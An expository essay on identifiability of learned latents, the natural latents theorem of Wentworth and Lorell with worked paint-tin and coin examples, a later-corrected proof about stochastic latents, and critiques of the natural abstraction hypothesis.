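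Each learner's model class excludes the other's latents. The PCA latents are not independent, because t₁ determines t₂ in the table, so the ICA learner cannot recover them. The ICA latents s₁ and s₂ have loadings (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart rather than orthogonal, so the PCA learner cannot recover them. The first PCA latent correlates at 0.53 with s₁ and at 0.85 with s₂, so it mixes two variables that the ICA learner separates. More data would only make each learner's estimate of its own latents more precise.

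The two learners here still agree up to a linear map, but only because both model classes are linear. Given any identifiable class and any fixed invertible transformation m, such as the swirl, we can replace every model in the class with one whose latents are m(z) and whose decoder first undoes m. The new class fits the same distributions as the old one, and its answers are just as unique. But a learner with the old class and a learner with the new one will disagree by m, which can be arbitrarily complicated. Identifiability within each class therefore doesn't limit how much learners from different classes can disagree.

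Theorists also use widely varying assumptions for nonlinear models. Moran and Aragam describe results that require each latent to have "anchor" observables, which depend on that latent alone. Other results require the latents to form distinct Gaussian clusters and the decoder to be piecewise linear. Another approach requires small changes in different latents to move the observables in perpendicular directions. A learner that satisfies one of these conditions need not satisfy the others.

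### The reply from shared simplicity biases

The swirl is a contrived transformation, and few people would expect a trained network to learn it. A defender of convergence could therefore reply that non-identifiability over all conceivable models does not show that actual learners differ. Actual learners may share a bias towards simple solutions and so arrive at the same member of a large equivalence class.

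Locatello and colleagues leave room for this reply when they say that their theorem does not make disentanglement impossible in practice. Real data may have structure that suitable inductive biases (preferences, built into a model or its training, for some solutions over others) could exploit. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* adds that some models may naturally converge to the true latents rather than a transformed version of them. The reply is also consistent with identifiability being a property of the model and not of the estimation method, because a training method that cannot make a model identifiable might still select the same solution every time.

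Convergence also asks less of these biases than disentanglement does, because the solutions that learners share need not contain the true factors.

Even so, defenders of the reply would have to show that the bias is precise enough to single out one of the remaining candidates, not just to rule out strange ones like the swirl. In the earlier example of the Gaussian test scores, one model has two coefficients of 2 and the other has four coefficients of √2 or −√2. Many training methods penalise the sum of the squared weights, which is 8 in both models, so this penalty favours neither. A penalty on the sum of the absolute values would favour the first model, with a total of 4 against 5.66, so whether simplicity settles the matter depends on how the learner measures it.

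They would also have to show that the learners share the bias. The ICA learner looks for independent causes and the PCA learner looks for perpendicular directions. Both criteria sound simple, but they lead to different solutions. Two networks with the same architecture and training procedure probably share many biases. But the natural abstraction hypothesis also covers people and very different machines, so one would need evidence that these learners rank the candidate solutions in the same order. A network built from piecewise-linear units needs many pieces to approximate a swirl, which is a reason to think that such networks tend not to learn one, but it isn't evidence about what is hard for a brain to represent.

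Finally, the bias has to be strong enough to overcome chance in training. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images, using six variants of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few latents and reconstructs the image from them. They kept the architecture, optimiser and number of latents the same and varied the method, the strength of its penalty and the random seed, with 50 seeds for each setting. They scored each model on how well it separated the known factors of the images. On average, the method explained 37% of the variance in the scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. They found no reliable way to tell a good run from a bad one without labels.

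In these models, runs that shared an architecture and optimiser did not all learn the same axes. The result is limited because the networks were small and the images artificial. The models also assumed standard Gaussian latents, whose distribution is unchanged by rotation, so there was no theoretical reason to expect every seed to produce the same axes. The scores measure how factors line up with individual coordinates, so two runs with different scores might still contain the same information up to a linear map.

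Training dynamics could supply the required shared bias. But to explain convergence with it, researchers would need to specify the bias independently and use it to predict which latents different learners will arrive at. A bias inferred only from two learners' agreement does not explain that agreement.

### Guarantees that depend on how the data are grouped

Identifiability can also fail when learners share a model class but receive their data in different forms. Results from causal representation learning, a field that tries to recover hidden causal variables from data such as images, show how much this matters. In *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024) argue that many of the field's guarantees rest on the same kind of assumption, namely that some property of the latents stays the same across certain groups of observations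 and that the learner knows which observations belong to which group. They present 30 existing identifiability results as special cases of their theorem.

What stays the same can be the exact value of a latent, as when two photographs show the same cup under different lamps. It can also be a distribution. When a biologist disables one gene, for instance, the latents that do not depend on it keep their distribution. The theorem then requires the following of the learner's encoder, the function from observations to latents:

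- Part of its output must have the same property across each group. In the cup example, that part must be identical for both photographs of a cup.
- This part must also retain all the information about the latents that stay the same, which prevents the encoder from giving every photograph the same output.

The invariance must also fail if any other latent affects the selected part of the output. For example, if this part also encoded information about the lamp, the two photographs of a cup would no longer get the same code. Under these conditions, the selected part contains all the information about the cup and nothing else.

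Yao and colleagues call this block-identifiability, because it separates the block of invariant latents from the rest but does not separate the latents within the block. If the cup's height and width are both in the block, a learner could store a nonlinear mixture of the two. To separate them, it would need further groups, such as pairs of different cups with the same height.

Suppose another learner sees the same photographs in random order, without the pairings. The distribution of single photographs is unchanged, but the theorem no longer applies, so the learner has no guarantee of separating cup from lamp. A third learner might be given only pairs that share a lamp, in which case the guarantee would cover the lighting but not the cup. Yao and colleagues prove that latents outside every invariant block are generally not identifiable. An exception can arise when these latents are independent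 of the invariant ones and the encoder loses no information about the observations. If cups and lamps vary independently, a learner given pairs that share a cup may also be able to isolate the lighting.

Rajendran and colleagues' theorem on identifying concepts from filtered datasets has a similar limit. It gives no guarantee for directions in latent space outside the span of the filtered concepts. If one learner gets datasets filtered by colour and another gets datasets filtered by size, the theorem covers colour for the first and size for the second.

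Yao and colleagues also tested whether such methods need real causal interventions or only invariance. They simulated three latents in a chain, where z₁ influences z₂ and z₂ influences z₃, and used an invertible neural network to generate observations from them. They then made a second dataset with a new distribution for z₂, while z₃ continued to respond to the old value of z₂. This makes no causal sense as an intervention, but it leaves the distributions of z₁ and z₃ unchanged. They trained a network to reconstruct the observations while keeping the distributions of two of its latents the same in both datasets. Those two latents predicted z₁ and z₃ well, with R² of 0.86 and 0.87, but hardly predicted z₂, with R² of 0.07. The experiment is small and artificial, but it supports the claim that invariance alone was enough. Training relied on knowing which dataset each observation came from.

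Not every identifiability result fits this account. Yao and colleagues say their framework does not directly include a line of proofs from nonlinear ICA with auxiliary variables. Those proofs also use information beyond single, unordered samples. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that nonlinear models can become identifiable if the data form a time series, or if the learner observes another variable that changes the distribution of the latents. The results that rely on anchors or Gaussian clusters restrict the model class instead of using groupings.

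Two learners with the same architecture can therefore see the same images yet have different guarantees, because only one knows the groupings. Whether physics supplies the same groupings to every learner is a separate question. A learner could try to infer the groups from the pooled data, which Yao and colleagues regard as a promising research direction. But inferred groups add no new observations, so any guarantee would depend on the assumptions of the method that finds them.

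Yao and colleagues suggest that the similar representations reported by Huh and colleagues may indicate that different training objectives respect some unknown symmetries, but they leave the precise formulation open. Naming such a symmetry and showing that each network's training enforces it would give researchers a specific, testable version of the shared-bias reply.

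## The natural latents theorem: when one learner's concept can be found in another's

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a uniqueness result that assumes almost nothing about the second learner. They start from a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made well known: two models can make exactly the same testable predictions and still have entirely different internal structures. Yet concepts seem to converge in practice. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before they heard it. Trained networks contain structures that people can interpret, and engineers can merge separately trained networks. (The merging example is weaker than it looks, because engineers usually merge networks that they fine-tuned from the same original.)

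None of this gives the guarantee of convergence that Wentworth and Lorell want. Identifiability theorists usually ask which assumptions make a model's latents unique, whereas Wentworth and Lorell ask which of its own latents a learner can be sure of finding in another learner's model.

### Mediation and redundancy

The two learners, Alice and Bob, are ideal Bayesian reasoners who each model two observables, X₁ and X₂. They assign the same probability to every pair of values but may disagree about everything else. Alice's latent is A and Bob's is B, and each may consist of several variables.

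A latent mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent of each other once the latent is known. For Bob's latent this means

P(x₁, x₂ | b) = P(x₁ | b) · P(x₂ | b)

for all values x₁, x₂ and b. For example, the bias of a die mediates between two rolls, since someone who knows the bias learns nothing about the second roll from the first. Mediation holds approximately, with error ε, if X₁ still carries at most ε bits of information about X₂ when the latent is known. This error is the KL divergence between the actual joint distribution and the one that exact mediation would give.

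A latent is redundant if each observable is enough to work it out alone. For Alice's latent this means there are functions f₁ and f₂ with

A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The colour of a bicycle is redundant over small patches of a photograph to the extent that any one patch reveals the colour. The approximate version of redundancy uses conditional entropy. H(A|X₁) is the average uncertainty about A, in bits, that remains once X₁ is known. It is 0 if X₁ determines A, and 1 if A is still as uncertain as a fair coin flip. Redundancy holds with error ε if H(A|X₁) and H(A|X₂) are both at most ε.

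A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant. Suppose two tins of paint come from one batch, which is red or blue with equal chance. Each tin is also slightly overfull or slightly underfull, with equal chance and independently of everything else. X₁ is the colour and fill of the first tin, and X₂ is the colour and fill of the second. The joint probabilities are:

| First tin | Second: red, over | Second: red, under | Second: blue, over | Second: blue, under |
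|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, over | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Red, under | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue, over | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Blue, under | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

Colour is a natural latent here. It can be determined from either tin, and once it is known, neither tin gives any more information about the other. Colour and the first tin's fill together also mediate, but they are not redundant, because the first tin's fill cannot be determined from the second tin. A constant, such as the number 7, is redundant but does not mediate.

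### The proof and its converse

The main theorem is that every mediator determines every redundant latent. If B mediates between X₁ and X₂, and A is redundant over them, then A is a function of B. Wentworth and Lorell prove it with diagrams of probabilistic dependence. The exact case with two observables also has a short elementary proof:

1. Since A is redundant, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal. Bob assigns the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂ as Alice does, so the two functions are also equal in his model, even if he has never thought of A.
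2. Fix a value b of Bob's latent. Given b, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
3. Let q be the probability, given b, that f₁(X₁) takes some particular value a. Since the two functions are equal, q is also the probability that both take the value a. Since they are independent, that probability is q². So q = q², and q is 0 or 1.
4. Each value of B therefore allows only one value of A.

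In other words, whatever X₁ and X₂ both reveal must pass through the mediator, so the mediator contains it. With approximate conditions, the errors add up:

H(A|B) ≤ mediation error of B + H(A|X₁) + H(A|X₂)

Three corollaries follow. A natural latent is redundant, so every other mediator determines it, which makes it the smallest mediator. Because it is also a mediator, it determines every other redundant latent and is therefore the largest one. If Alice and Bob each have a natural latent over the same X₁ and X₂, each latent determines the other. Wentworth and Lorell call such latents isomorphic, meaning they carry the same information under different labels. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) had already stated versions of these results.

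Conversely, if Alice's latent mediates and is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's latent whichever mediator he uses, then it must be natural. Bob might use X₁ itself, which always mediates because X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob might instead use X₂, so her latent must also be a function of X₂. It is therefore redundant, and since it also mediates, it is natural. The assumption that Alice's latent mediates is necessary because a constant is a function of every latent Bob could have, whether or not the constant mediates.

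### Two thousand flips of a coin

Wentworth and Lorell work through the error bound for a coin of unknown bias. Carol thinks every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. She flips the coin in two batches of 1,000, X₁ and X₂, and notes the median of each, which is the side that came up more often. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, and the median of X₁ is approximately redundant.

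The first batch determines its own median, so one redundancy error is 0. The second batch usually has the same median, but the two can differ if the coin is nearly fair. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that someone who sees only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. A rough estimate gives a similar figure. With a thousand flips, one can estimate the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in real doubt only for biases between about 0.47 and 0.53. Carol gives that range a probability of 0.06, and within it the uncertainty is roughly one bit.

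If we use 0.058 for both redundancy errors, the theorem implies that the bias determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Someone who knows the bias can then guess the median with an error rate of at most 6%, because the error rate of the best guess about a yes-or-no variable is at most half the variable's uncertainty in bits. Adding the actual redundancy errors, 0 and 0.058, gives a bound of 0.058 bits. A direct calculation gives a true uncertainty of about 0.04 bits, so neither bound is far off.

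The median is redundant but not natural, because it accounts for less than one of the roughly 3.9 bits of information that the two batches carry about each other. If the median were Alice's only latent, her model would leave most of that information unexplained. Every mediator still determines the median, because the main theorem requires only that the median be redundant.

### When a natural latent exists

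Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact one exists if and only if there is a deterministic constraint f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), and X₁ and X₂ are independent given this shared value. In the table of paint tins, the constraint is that the colours match, which produces the blocks of zeros. Given the colour, the fills are independent.

If the table has no zeros, any natural latent is trivial. Every pair of values then has positive probability, so f₁(x₁) must equal f₂(x₂) for every x₁ and x₂, which makes both functions constant. A constant mediates between X₁ and X₂ only if they are independent.

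This rules out an exact natural latent in the earlier example of test scores that arise from general ability and luck. General ability mediates between the scores, but neither score determines it. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that Alice will find general ability in Bob's model, and his model might not contain it. In that example, the learner that used the verbal score as its first latent had a mediator, but nobody could compute general ability from it.

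Small departures from the exact conditions weaken the conclusion less. Suppose the second tin is accidentally the other colour in one pair out of a hundred. The table then has no zeros, so there is no longer an exact natural latent. But the first tin's colour still mediates exactly, the first tin determines it, and the second tin leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about it. Any mediator Bob could use therefore leaves at most 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the first tin's colour.

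Wentworth and Lorell expect most interesting natural latents to be approximate in this way, and their standard example is the temperature of a gas. X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two separate chunks of a gas at equilibrium. Each chunk contains so many molecules that it gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, and the two estimates almost always agree closely, which is the approximate constraint. Because molecular motion is chaotic, Wentworth and Lorell expect chunks that are not too close together to be nearly independent given the temperature.

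The argument extends to other systems. If part of a system's state almost certainly stays the same over some period while everything else becomes random, that part should be an approximate natural latent between the state at the start and the state at the end. This closely resembles Wentworth's original example of a box of bouncing balls. *Natural Latents* treats both the gas example and this one informally, and does not calculate the errors for either.

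### Latents that the observables do not determine

In the gas example, one chunk of gas determines the temperature only approximately. The later digits are uncertain, and a continuous quantity has infinitely many digits, so H(A|X₁) is not small. The bias of a coin has the same problem. One can round either quantity, but coarse rounding discards information that the observables share and so weakens mediation.

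Wentworth and Lorell had therefore also used a looser definition. A stochastic natural latent must mediate between X₁ and X₂, but the observables need not determine it. Once either observable is known, the other must give no further information about the latent. A latent that meets the stricter definition above is a deterministic natural latent. One commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) gives the example of a room whose temperature affects both whether a mirror fogs up and whether you get goose pimples. Once you have seen the mirror, you may learn almost nothing more about the temperature from your skin, though you still do not know it exactly. The deterministic counterpart would be a coarser variable with two values, one for temperatures at which the mirror fogs up and one for the rest. Another commenter points out that this works only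 if the mirror and the skin react at about the same temperatures.

In the exact case, every stochastic natural latent has a deterministic counterpart. For the paint tins, adding random noise to the colour gives a stochastic natural latent, and removing the noise recovers the colour. In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that if a stochastic natural latent exists with small errors, so does a deterministic one whose errors are larger by at most a fixed factor. As a result, they planned to stop using stochastic latents almost entirely.

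One step of that proof was wrong. It replaces the latent with a new one, drawn at random from the latent's distribution given only one observable. In the mirror example, this means looking only at the mirror and drawing a temperature from those that fit it. The new latent meets one redundancy condition exactly, and *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* claimed that the error on the other condition grows at most ninefold. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen describe a fatal flaw they found in the proof of this claim. The proof shrinks all the errors towards zero and keeps only the leading terms of an approximation, but the probabilities shrink too, so the dropped terms do not become negligible. Harwood and Gillen found a case in which the error grows more than tenfold, and later a family of cases in which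 the growth has no limit.

Lorell's *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, from October 2025, concedes the error. It proves that the step works with a different measure of the distance between distributions, but the original question stayed open until August 2026. The 2025 announcement now begins with a notice that attempts to repair the old proof failed and a link to a new proof.

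Lorell produced the new proof with the help of language models and wrote it in Lean, which lets a computer check every step. The proof covers any two observables with finitely many values. It shows that for every stochastic latent, there is a deterministic one whose three errors (one for mediation, two for redundancy) add up to at most C times the stochastic latent's total. C was 1,771 at first, and contributors have since reported lowering it to 96. Numerical searches suggest that the smallest C that works is around 2.

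This settles the question in principle for two observables, but with C at 96 the guaranteed bound is often no better than what a constant latent achieves. A constant latent has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is the information that X₁ and X₂ share. The theorem therefore guarantees an improvement on it only if the stochastic latent's total error is less than about 1% of the shared information. In the coin example, the bias mediates exactly, and each batch adds about half a bit about the bias to what the other batch reveals, so the total error is about 1 bit. The theorem then guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 96 bits, but a constant latent already achieves 3.9. If C were 2, the bound would be 2 bits, which is better than the constant latent.

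None of this affects the theorems in *Natural Latents*, which concern deterministic latents and do not use the faulty step. It does affect how widely the theorems apply, because quantities like temperature fit the stochastic definition more easily than the deterministic one.

### Comparison with an identifiability theorem

The natural latents theorem and the linear identifiability theorem of Roeder and colleagues both start from two learners that make the same predictions, but the theorems' other assumptions are about different things.

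| | Linear identifiability | Natural latents |
|---|---|---|
| Learners | Both have a dot-product readout, the same embedding dimension and diverse outputs | Bob has any latent that mediates, and Alice has a natural latent |
| Data | Inputs with their outputs | Pairs of X₁ and X₂, with an agreed division between them |
| Equal predictions | p(y\|x) for every input and output | P(X₁, X₂) |
| Conclusion | An invertible linear map relates the embeddings | Alice's latent is a function of Bob's |

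The largest difference is in the model class. Bob's latents can have any number of dimensions and any distribution, and any function can relate them to the observables. If he replaces his latent with an invertible transformation of it, the new latent mediates just as well. The swirl, which undermined identifiability for nonlinear models, is therefore not a problem here, because the theorem does not identify the latent more precisely than up to such a transformation. The theorem could apply to a person and a neural network even if they didn't share an architecture, a prior or a preference for simple solutions.

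Mediation still restricts what we can take Bob's latent to be. Suppose the two tins also share a brand, and B is only the colour. Then B leaves part of the connection between the tins unexplained, so the theorem does not apply to it. We could add variables to B until it mediates, and adding X₁ would always be enough, but the more we add, the less we learn from the theorem about any particular concept of Bob's.

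This freedom requires the distribution to have a natural latent. Alice can in principle check this, because both conditions on her latent concern her own model. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use such a check to find out which concepts will survive a change of theory, without knowing the new theory in advance. If the new theory makes the same predictions about two parts of the world as the old one, and its latents fully explain the connection between those parts, then the old theory's natural latents over them are functions of the new theory's latents.

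Neither learner needs labels or interventions, but they have to agree on what counts as X₁ and X₂. This division serves some of the same purpose as the groupings in Yao and colleagues' theorem. Let X₁ and X₂ be two photographs of the same cup, each taken under its own lamp. If each photograph shows the cup completely, the cup is a natural latent, because either photograph reveals it and the lamps are chosen independently. As in Yao and colleagues' result, the guarantee covers the cup only as a whole. Whether different learners would arrive at the same division on their own is a separate question.

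Alice and Bob need to make the same predictions only about X₁ and X₂, but those predictions must match exactly, because the error bounds allow only for imperfect mediation and redundancy.

The converse also explains why so few latents qualify. Alice's latent has to be redundant because Bob may use X₁ or X₂ as his latent. If we had reason to exclude such choices, Alice might get a guarantee for other latents too. Identifiability theorists likewise gain guarantees by narrowing the model class.

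### What Bob's latent may look like

Bob's freedom also limits what the conclusion implies about his concepts. If his latent is all of X₁, then "Alice's latent is a function of Bob's" means only that Alice's latent is a function of the data, which redundancy already requires.

Bob may not even have a variable that resembles Alice's. In the paint example, suppose he stores the first tin as two bits. The first bit is 1 if the tin is red or overfull but not both, and the second is 1 if the tin is overfull.

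| First tin | Bob's first bit | Bob's second bit |
|---|---|---|
| Red, over | 0 | 1 |
| Red, under | 1 | 0 |
| Blue, over | 1 | 1 |
| Blue, under | 0 | 0 |

Together the two bits determine the colour: red if they differ, blue if they match. But neither bit alone gives any information about colour, and the best linear prediction from both explains none of its variance. A researcher who searched Bob's model for a colour variable, or fitted a linear regression to his latents, would therefore miss that they determine colour. With more variables, the function that recovers Alice's latent could be far more complicated, and the theorem sets no limit on how hard it is to find or compute.

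The natural abstraction hypothesis requires Bob to use the concept, not merely have the information needed to compute it. Wentworth and Lorell offer two informal reasons to expect that he will. First, a system that predicts some observables from others through a narrow channel benefits from sending only what the prediction needs, and a natural latent is the smallest variable that suffices. Second, a system whose conclusions must not depend on any single input benefits from tracking what many inputs reveal, and a natural latent is the largest variable of that kind.

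If Alice has an exact natural latent A, then A is a function of Bob's mediator B, and B contains H(B) − H(A) bits of information beyond A. For the paint tins, colour takes 1 bit and Bob's pair of bits takes 2, so he stores 1 bit more than he needs to mediate between the tins. If Bob used the fewest bits that still allow mediation, the difference would be 0, and his latent would be the colour under some labelling. A shared bias towards compression, the kind of bias that defenders of convergence appeal to, would therefore lead Alice and Bob to the same latent.

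But real learners have other uses for their latents. If Bob also has to know how much paint is in the first tin, he has a good reason to store its fill, and no code for colour and fill is shorter than his two bits. Compression alone would give him no reason to keep colour as a separate variable.

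## Whether the world supplies the variables: proponents of natural abstractions and their critics

The natural latents theorem applies only to learners that divide the world into the same X₁ and X₂, much as the guarantees in causal representation learning depend on known groupings. This condition is harmless if the world imposes the same division on every learner, but if learners choose the division themselves, they may choose differently, and the theorem may guarantee nothing.

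### How proponents read the evidence

Wentworth and Lorell cite three works as evidence that convergence is largely the default outcome in practice: Huh and colleagues' paper on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a paper on finding interpretable features in language models, and a blog post on model merging. The online version of *Natural Latents* cites only two other works, Judea Pearl's textbook on causality and an article by Quine. None of the five is about independent component analysis, disentanglement or causal representation learning, though a short reference list doesn't show what Wentworth and Lorell think of those fields.

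In 2023, Chan, Lang and Jenner criticised Wentworth's research for engaging too little with existing work. They name disentanglement as a field with similar tools and motives. They also report that Wentworth set aside a related theory, partial information decomposition, because it deals with small systems, for which he does not expect a satisfactory definition of redundancy to exist. The theory splits what two variables reveal about a third into shared, unique and joint parts.

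Wentworth gives little weight to individual experiments on trained networks. In *E. G. Blee-Goldman's Shortform*, Blee-Goldman asked him whether a paper by Jack Morris on the shared geometry of text embeddings was evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis. He answered that it technically was, but that the right way to think about it was "it's probably irrelevant". By default, he assumes that empirical machine learning papers do not measure what their authors think they measure. When a reader of *Natural Latents* asked about applications to AI safety, one of its two authors replied that anyone trying to apply the theory directly to language models was probably very confused about natural abstractions, language and agency.

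Wentworth is more willing to draw on interpretability research as a whole. In *Why Care About Natural Latents?* he says that results from still-primitive techniques suggest networks' internal concepts are "not totally alien". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* he contrasts his view with that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of alignment research. Wentworth's best guess is that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis and expects AI systems to have concepts fundamentally alien to ours, at least where it matters.

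These statements are hard to reconcile completely. If similar representations in different networks show that convergence is the default, another such result should be at least some further evidence for it. Perhaps Wentworth sees the experiments as a reason to look for a theory and expects the theory to establish convergence. Much then depends on whether the theory's conditions hold outside the examples, beginning with the division into observables.

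### Two particles described in two ways

Chan, Lang and Jenner object that every definition of natural abstractions depends on how one divides a system into variables. Even trivial changes to this division can affect which information is redundant. If we add a copy of every variable, all the information in the system becomes redundant. If we combine all the variables into one, no information is redundant because there is no other variable to share it.

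Their more interesting example is a pair of particles on a line that are always on the same side of the origin. Suppose a coin flip decides whether both particles land near +5 or both land near −5, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 added to each position. A particle lands on the wrong side of the origin less than once in three million times, so either position reveals the side almost perfectly. Given the side, the positions x₁ and x₂ are independent. The side is therefore a natural latent with negligible error, and the positions share about 1 bit of information.

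Physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and its separation instead:

c = (x₁ + x₂)/2 and d = x₁ − x₂

Whichever side the particles are on, d is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2, and it is independent of c. The two new variables therefore share no information, and the only natural latent over them is a constant. The new description loses nothing, since the sign of c still gives the side, but d does not give it, so the side is no longer redundant.

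Suppose Alice divides the system by particle and Bob divides it into c and d. They agree on the probability of every arrangement of the particles. Alice needs a latent to explain why the particles are always on the same side, and the side is the smallest latent that explains this. Bob finds that c and d are independent, so he needs no latent. If he uses one anyway, the theorem does not guarantee that it determines the side, because it need not mediate between the particles' positions.

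A general preference for independent variables might settle which description to use. In this example, it would favour Bob's. We can write the positions as x₁ = c + d/2 and x₂ = c − d/2, which is a noiseless linear model with independent latents. The classical theorem of independent component analysis (ICA) allows at most one Gaussian latent, and c is not Gaussian because it has two peaks. An ICA learner that observes the positions will therefore recover c and d, up to order and scale.

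This is consistent with the natural latents theorem. The ICA learner's two latents together determine both positions, so they mediate between the positions, and they also determine the side. But the example shows that an identifiability theorem can single out exactly the variables over which the natural latent disappears. A learner that treated c and d as its basic description of the system and looked for redundancy between them would find none.

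### The reply from locality

Wentworth replied to the critics that the local, causal structure of the universe strongly favours one way of dividing it up, and that this is enough for abstractions to converge. He argued that it makes no sense to use variables that mix the states of several distant patches of space and time, and that an evolving creature's senses would not normally mix them. Learners can still describe each patch in their own way, but he considers this harmless.

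He is right about the last point. If Alice records x₁ and Bob records its cube, each can compute the other's number, so both can infer the same things. Independence given a latent is also unaffected. Any invertible change to the description of one observable therefore leaves the natural latents unchanged, provided it does not involve the other observable. Changing from positions to centre of mass and separation makes a difference because it involves both.

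One of the critics remained tentatively sceptical that locality excludes such changes. Physicists reasonably describe a large number of particles by their centre of mass and the distances from it. Many small local changes can also add up to one that is not local. For example, in a row of patches with one number each, one can replace the first two numbers with their sum and difference, then replace that difference and the third number with their sum and difference, and continue along the row. Each step involves only neighbours, but the last number ends up depending on every patch.

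The reply is stronger for latents that many patches reveal, because learners then don't have to agree exactly on how to divide the system. Suppose Alice divides a container of gas into left and right parts and Bob divides it into top and bottom parts, with gaps between the parts. Alice's natural latent is the temperature, which is also redundant over Bob's parts because any large chunk of the gas reveals it. If Bob's latent mediates between top and bottom, and both learners make the same predictions about these parts, the main theorem applied to Bob's division implies that his latent determines Alice's. The errors would be those for Bob's parts, not Alice's.

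This argument does not help with the two-particle example, because d does not reveal the side. But it suggests that differences in slicing matter less for temperature, or for the colour of a painted wall, than for a quantity that only two variables share. Locality would only have to limit learners to divisions whose patches each reveal the latent, rather than fix a unique division.

### Different sensors and different goals

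Sensors often mix the states of distant patches. When two people talk at once in a room with two microphones, each microphone records a weighted sum of both voices. Separating the voices is a standard application of ICA. An eye or a camera comes closer to what Wentworth has in mind, because its lens sends light from different places to different receptors.

A learner whose sensors mix distant patches has to recover the local variables before it can look for what they share. ICA can do this if the sources are independent, as two unrelated conversations may be. But natural latents are interesting when the patches are connected, and in the particle example ICA selected the description that removes the connection. The learner would need some other assumption to recover the patches, and two learners would have to share it.

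Sensors also determine how much detail a learner can distinguish. In a later discussion, Wentworth agreed that natural abstractions depend on the observer in this way, so learners with different senses might arrive at different summaries. He was less willing to accept that they depend on the learner's goals. The other participant suggested that pressure would be useless to someone who cared only about the position of one gas molecule. Wentworth answered that chaos soon makes the molecule's position unpredictable without extremely precise measurements. Given ordinary measurements, pressure, volume and temperature contain everything that helps predict the later state of the gas, including that molecule's position.

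This seems right for most goals. A molecule in ordinary air collides billions of times a second, so only a learner that could measure and act on extremely short timescales could use its exact path. But the answer doesn't show that the other learner would track pressure. Pressure may carry no information about where the molecule is, and then a learner interested only in the molecule's position has no reason to represent pressure. So a goal can make an abstraction useless to a learner even if it can't supply a better one.

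Wentworth adds that the more dangerous and useful AI systems will have general intelligence, and that some goals encourage it. For example, a player who learns a game's winning conditions only near the end should gather resources and information that would help under many possible winning conditions. Such a learner benefits from tracking many abstractions and from being able to pick up new ones. Similarly, people cannot see infrared light but have built cameras that detect it. This argument supports the subclaim that general learners can acquire the same abstractions more than it supports the claim that they will be using the same ones at any given time.

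### Different scales

A further objection comes from the philosophy of physics. Temperature is the standard example of an abstraction that physics supplies, but deriving thermodynamics from the motion of molecules requires someone to choose which microscopic states to treat as the same. To explain why entropy increases, physicists usually also assume that the universe began with very low entropy, which the laws of motion do not imply.

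Critics who take this line also doubt that theories at different scales fit together into one description. The limits that connect them are often singular, meaning that what holds at the limit differs in kind from what holds close to it. For example, as the wavelength of light shrinks towards zero, interference fringes grow finer but do not fade, whereas the theory of light rays has no fringes. On this view, physics is a patchwork of theories, each with its own concepts, and a learner's concepts will depend on which part it deals with.

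If so, the agreement among present AI systems has a more modest explanation. Developers train them on photographs, text and code that people produced at the human scale with human instruments, and the systems share many inductive biases. A defender of convergence could answer that learners will agree once they have data of every kind, from satellite images to protein structures. The critics reply that people chose what to measure here too, and that data from more scales may produce more separate sets of concepts rather than one.

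The objection weakens the idea of one final representation of reality more than it weakens the natural latents theorem. The theorem concerns a particular pair of observables, and a patchwork could contain natural latents at every scale. Two learners that observe a gas in chunks a millimetre wide may both need its temperature, whatever they would find by looking at single molecules. A person and a language model trained on human writing also share much of their data, so the objection matters less for them than for a system trained on, for example, raw signals from a particle detector.

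But it does weaken any inference from agreement among current networks to agreement among all capable learners. It also identifies a step that the mathematics does not cover, from defining a natural latent to claiming that the important variables in our world generally satisfy the definition. In slides on the hypothesis, Wentworth treats part of this step as an empirical finding. He says that "we can pick the chunks so that the summaries are low-dimensional", and that something like this must often be true for science to work. The success of science is good evidence that such chunks exist, but weaker evidence that a learner with other senses and interests would pick the same ones.

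### Concepts that fade with distance

Chan, Lang and Jenner also object that the theorems available in 2023 often described an infinite limit, while useful concepts apply at finite distances. For example, a gear's rotation speed matters to someone a few feet away, even though noise has erased all information about it in another galaxy.

Their main target is Wentworth's Telephone theorem, named after the whispering game. It concerns a chain of variables M₁, M₂, … in which each depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. The information that Mₙ carries about M₁ never increases along the chain and cannot fall below zero, so it must level off. The theorem shows that each Mₙ has a summary containing all its information about M₁, and that these summaries converge, so neighbouring variables far along the chain give nearly the same summary.

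A small calculation shows what this leaves out. Let M₁ consist of two independent fair bits. At each step, noise flips the first bit with probability 1% and the second with probability 0.01%. The table shows how much information about each bit, measured in bits, remains after a given number of steps.

| Steps | First bit (1% error per step) | Second bit (0.01% error per step) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
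| 10 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| 300 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| 100,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

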